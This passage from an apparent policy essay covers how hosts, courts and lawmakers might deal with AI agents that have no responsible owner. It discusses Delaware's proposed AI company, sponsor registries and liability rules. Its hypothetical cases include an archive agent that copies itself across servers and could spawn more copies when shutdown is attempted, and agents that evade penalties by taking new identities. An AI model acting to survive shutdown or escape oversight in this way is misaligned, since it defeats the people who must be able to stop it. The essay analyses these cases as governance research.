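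The programmer may still be a responsible human. He knows that the agent is running, and everyone knows who he is. If the host would close the server at his request, he can stop the agent without its cooperation. He is probably answerable as well. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). His announcement doesn't change any of this. But if he paid for the server anonymously, the host may have no way to recognize him, and then the answer is still "no".

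In the fake bills case, some assessors will refuse to write "no responsible human" because someone instructs the agent most weekdays. Writing "no" assumes that the account records lead to nobody, so the entry should stay "unknown" until investigators have checked the records.

For the archive, the grade for stopping depends on whether there are copies that nobody has found. Even if there are only the five known copies, and each shutdown attempt independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one copy survives and can start again. An assessor who suspects a sixth copy should write 3.

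### Matching the response to the findings

The developer can do little in any of these cases. It can tell hosts how its model usually behaves, or publish a warning, but other people have to take the steps below.

| Response | Who can take it | When it fits | What a mistake costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Anyone | Somebody may still be responsible | Little, though it may warn a criminal |
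| Temporary suspension | The host | Nobody answers, and the agent could do harm | Missed work for the owner and customers |
| Frozen funds | A bank, a payment company or a court | The agent is collecting or spending money that it shouldn't | Unpaid bills, which may stop an honest agent |
| Report | Anyone | There may be a crime, or copies on several hosts | Suspicion of an innocent operator |
| Removal | Hosts and the owners of the machines | Nobody claims the agent, or copies keep starting | Records that nobody can restore |

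The bird agent needs only an email to the student, and the university can pause it if she doesn't reply. The subtitle agent also calls for a notice, sent to both its creator and its customers, asking whether anyone will take charge of it. If nobody does, whether to pause it or let it keep running is a policy decision for the host.

If the host in the fake-bills case suspends the server at once, the operator will rent another under a different stolen name. It is better for the host to preserve its records and go to the police first, while the payment company blocks incoming payments so that no victim loses money. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) also mentions proposals for making some agent actions reversible, which would help anyone who had already paid. Freezing cryptocurrency is harder. As Qu and colleagues point out, nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level,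 so in practice investigators depend on exchanges and shops refusing to take the money.

The archive's hosts should all suspend the agent at the same hour, because any copy they miss could react by making more. The two strangers need a warning and help securing their computers. Each host should save the agent's files before deleting anything, because the files are evidence and, in this case, also a useful archive that a library might adopt.

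How sure a host should be before it suspends an agent depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that nobody is responsible for the agent. H is the harm that a suspension would prevent if nobody is, and C is the cost of suspending an agent whose owner is looking after it properly. Suspending is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

> p > C ÷ (C + H)

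Suppose that pausing a translation agent for two weeks would cost an attentive owner $600 in missed deadlines, but would prevent $200 of expected harm if she had vanished. The host should then be at least 75% sure that she is gone before pausing it. For an agent that could do $50,000 of harm in the same two weeks, 1.2% is enough. All these amounts are guesses, and the formula assumes that an attentive owner would prevent the harm herself, which is false if the owner is a swindler. The formula still explains why a host can reasonably pause a dangerous agent on weak evidence that its owner is gone, and leave a low-risk one running on stronger evidence.

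The threshold for removal is much higher. If deleting the files of an owned agent would cost $20,000, the first host would have to be 99% sure that the agent had no owner. Deleting a paused agent also prevents very little further harm, so there is rarely any hurry.

Some agents are too useful to switch off suddenly. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that has become embedded in payments or a supply chain to a bank that is too big to fail. Finding a temporary caretaker for such an agent is better than suspending it, even if it clearly has no owner.

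Wrongly concluding that an agent has a responsible human can do more harm than missing one who exists. If a host stops an innocent owner's agent by mistake, the owner will usually complain within days, and the host can restart it. If an assessor mistakes a front man for the responsible human, the search for the real operator ends and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

### Bans and human sponsors

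Lawmakers could settle the subtitle agent's case in advance by banning agents without owners. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a total ban would probably make things worse. If legitimate businesses had to refuse all such agents, the remaining ones could earn money only from crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which in his view made the drug trade more harmful.

The argument holds for agents that adapt to survive, and for people who release them on purpose. It is much weaker against a rule aimed at abandoned agents. If every host paused servers whose operators had stopped checking in, the bird agent would stop running. It wouldn't turn to crime, because it isn't trying to keep itself running.

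Qu and colleagues doubt that any ban could be complete. They argue that regulation reduces the number of agents whose makers obey the law but doesn't stop anonymous ones, and that an agent can spread itself across several cloud companies and countries. Reducing the number still seems well worthwhile, although they warn that even a few agents could do disproportionate damage, as early computer viruses did.

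They would put more effort into prevention. Hosts could watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, businesses could make fully automated participation slower or more expensive, and sensitive services could check for a human. Watching server rentals might catch the archive agent on the day it rented three servers, but it would also raise many false alarms, since ordinary companies rent servers automatically whenever their traffic rises. None of the three measures would find the bird agent, which never rents or buys anything.

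Several proposals from 2026 would require or encourage a link to a human instead. Markovic describes a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on companies run entirely by software. Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have a person whom the authorities can identify, who actually controls the company and answers for its actions. They would also create a national registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor, and they suggest using anti-money-laundering standards to deny banking to companies without such a person. They admit they don't yet know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human.

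Estonia has drafted a more modest plan that would let a person register a code for an agent acting on their behalf. At first only individuals could register, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and recommended against approving the draft. It said that registration doesn't make an agent secure, and that an agent with weak security and broad powers could make the whole system less safe. Because the first phase would exclude companies, it wouldn't help with an agent that an engineer left running when she changed jobs.

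In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make providers link each agent to the identity of its human operator, according to CyberScoop. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill is about agents that consumers use for shopping and similar activities on large platforms. Agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorization, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). That would help a shop tell whether a customer had sent the agent, but it would do nothing about an agent that pays for its own server and never uses a large platform.

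*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most far-reaching technical system, which would register each agent under at least one identified person or organization, check the agent's legal authority whenever it acts, and be able to revoke that authority. It also warns that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. The archive agent's five copies are unregistered and can copy themselves, and a registry would affect them only if hosts refused to serve unregistered agents.

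### Delaware's company for agents

Delaware officials have proposed a draft law that would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose daily business an AI agent would manage during a supervised 30-month trial. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that banning such companies would fail and push them offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure. Neither author is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework.

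The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), does well on three of the four conditions for a responsible human. Each AIC would have exactly one member, the equivalent of an owner. In the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware organization, and its application would have to name an individual as its contact. The member would report periodically to the state, so it would be unlikely to forget the agent, and it would have to swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent.

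Answerability is weaker. The member would owe the AIC's debts only if the AIC had too little capital, the member used it for fraud or a willful violation of law, or the member let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the subtitle agent belonged to a properly funded AIC and leaked a studio's unreleased film by mistake, the studio could collect whatever the AIC had, but probably no more.

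Owners of ordinary companies have similar protection, as a supporter of the bill told Spotlight Delaware. But ordinary companies have managers who can go to prison. Hoel and Aguirre argue that a company without such managers will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. They imagine thousands of these companies, registered in the Marshall Islands, moving their assets to one another as soon as a regulator pursues one of them.

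Legislators will probably introduce the bill next year. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the bill already has critics in Washington, where House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked the governor for documents about it on October 26.

### Legal status for an agent nobody owns

Every rule that requires a sponsor fails once the sponsor dies or hides. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the agent itself needs a default legal status, so that a court always has something to sanction. A court could then seize the archive agent's money or revoke its registration without first looking for an heir.

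They recognize that an agent could escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a dishonest business closes to avoid its debts and reopens under a new name. They propose making new identities expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules. That might deter an agent that plans ahead and wants to keep its money, but it would have no effect on the bird agent, which has nothing to lose.

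The strongest objection is that full legal personality could shield the people who launch these agents from liability. Qu and colleagues warn that people could profit from an agent and leave it to face the lawsuits. If the subtitle agent were a full legal person, its programmer could tell an injured customer to sue the agent, which has $3,000. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds and would keep people liable if they materially enabled the deployment or benefited from it. The customer could then collect the $3,000 and sue the programmer for the rest.

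This seems the better rule, since it gives victims a second source of money without taking away the first. It also makes legal personality less necessary. A law that lets courts seize an ownerless agent's funds would provide most of the benefit without requiring anyone to decide whether the agent is a person.

Such a law would also avoid a conflict with states that reject AI personhood. At least four US states have rejected it, according to Markovic. According to BillTrack50's summary, one state bill would attribute everything an AI system holds to the responsible humans or organizations. That rule is sensible for the subtitle agent, but it doesn't determine who gets the archive agent's money if its owner left no heirs.

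*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state can dissolve any corporation it creates, so an AI-run corporation already has an off-switch. But dissolution ends only the legal entity. If Delaware dissolved an AIC, the program would keep running until the AIC's member or the program's host stopped it.

### Liability when the weights are public

Qu and colleagues would have everyone who materially enables an agent stay liable, especially where safeguards that the law requires are missing. Read broadly, this could make the developer of an open-weight model liable for every agent that runs on it. The emphasis on missing safeguards suggests a narrower reading, in which a developer could be liable if it skipped a required safety test before release, but not if it met its duties and has never heard of the agent. AB 316 doesn't settle whether the developer is liable, because it removes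 only one defense and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

Ball is skeptical of restricting open-weight models to prevent self-sovereign agents, because he expects such agents to arrive whatever lawmakers do, even if they ban the models. He adds that one could plausibly want more open-weight models, because people will need them to defend themselves. Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models this way in July, when hosted models refused to analyze the attack. That is one good example, but attackers can use the same models. Still, the defensive use is a reason not to make developers pay for every misuse, since many would stop publishing weights.

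Liability is therefore best placed on the people who launch an agent or collect its profits. But they may be dead, penniless or impossible to find, as in the archive case. Leibo and colleagues suggest setting money aside in advance, and trace the idea to Roman law, under which a slave could do business with a separate fund that limited the owner's liability. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes starting with liability for the human sponsor and gradually moving to compulsory insurance and deposits as the market matures.

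Abandoning sponsors completely would be a mistake, because compensating a victim doesn't correct the agent's later errors. Insurance might still preserve some of the sponsor's role, since an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to ask who can switch the agent off, and to ask again at each renewal.
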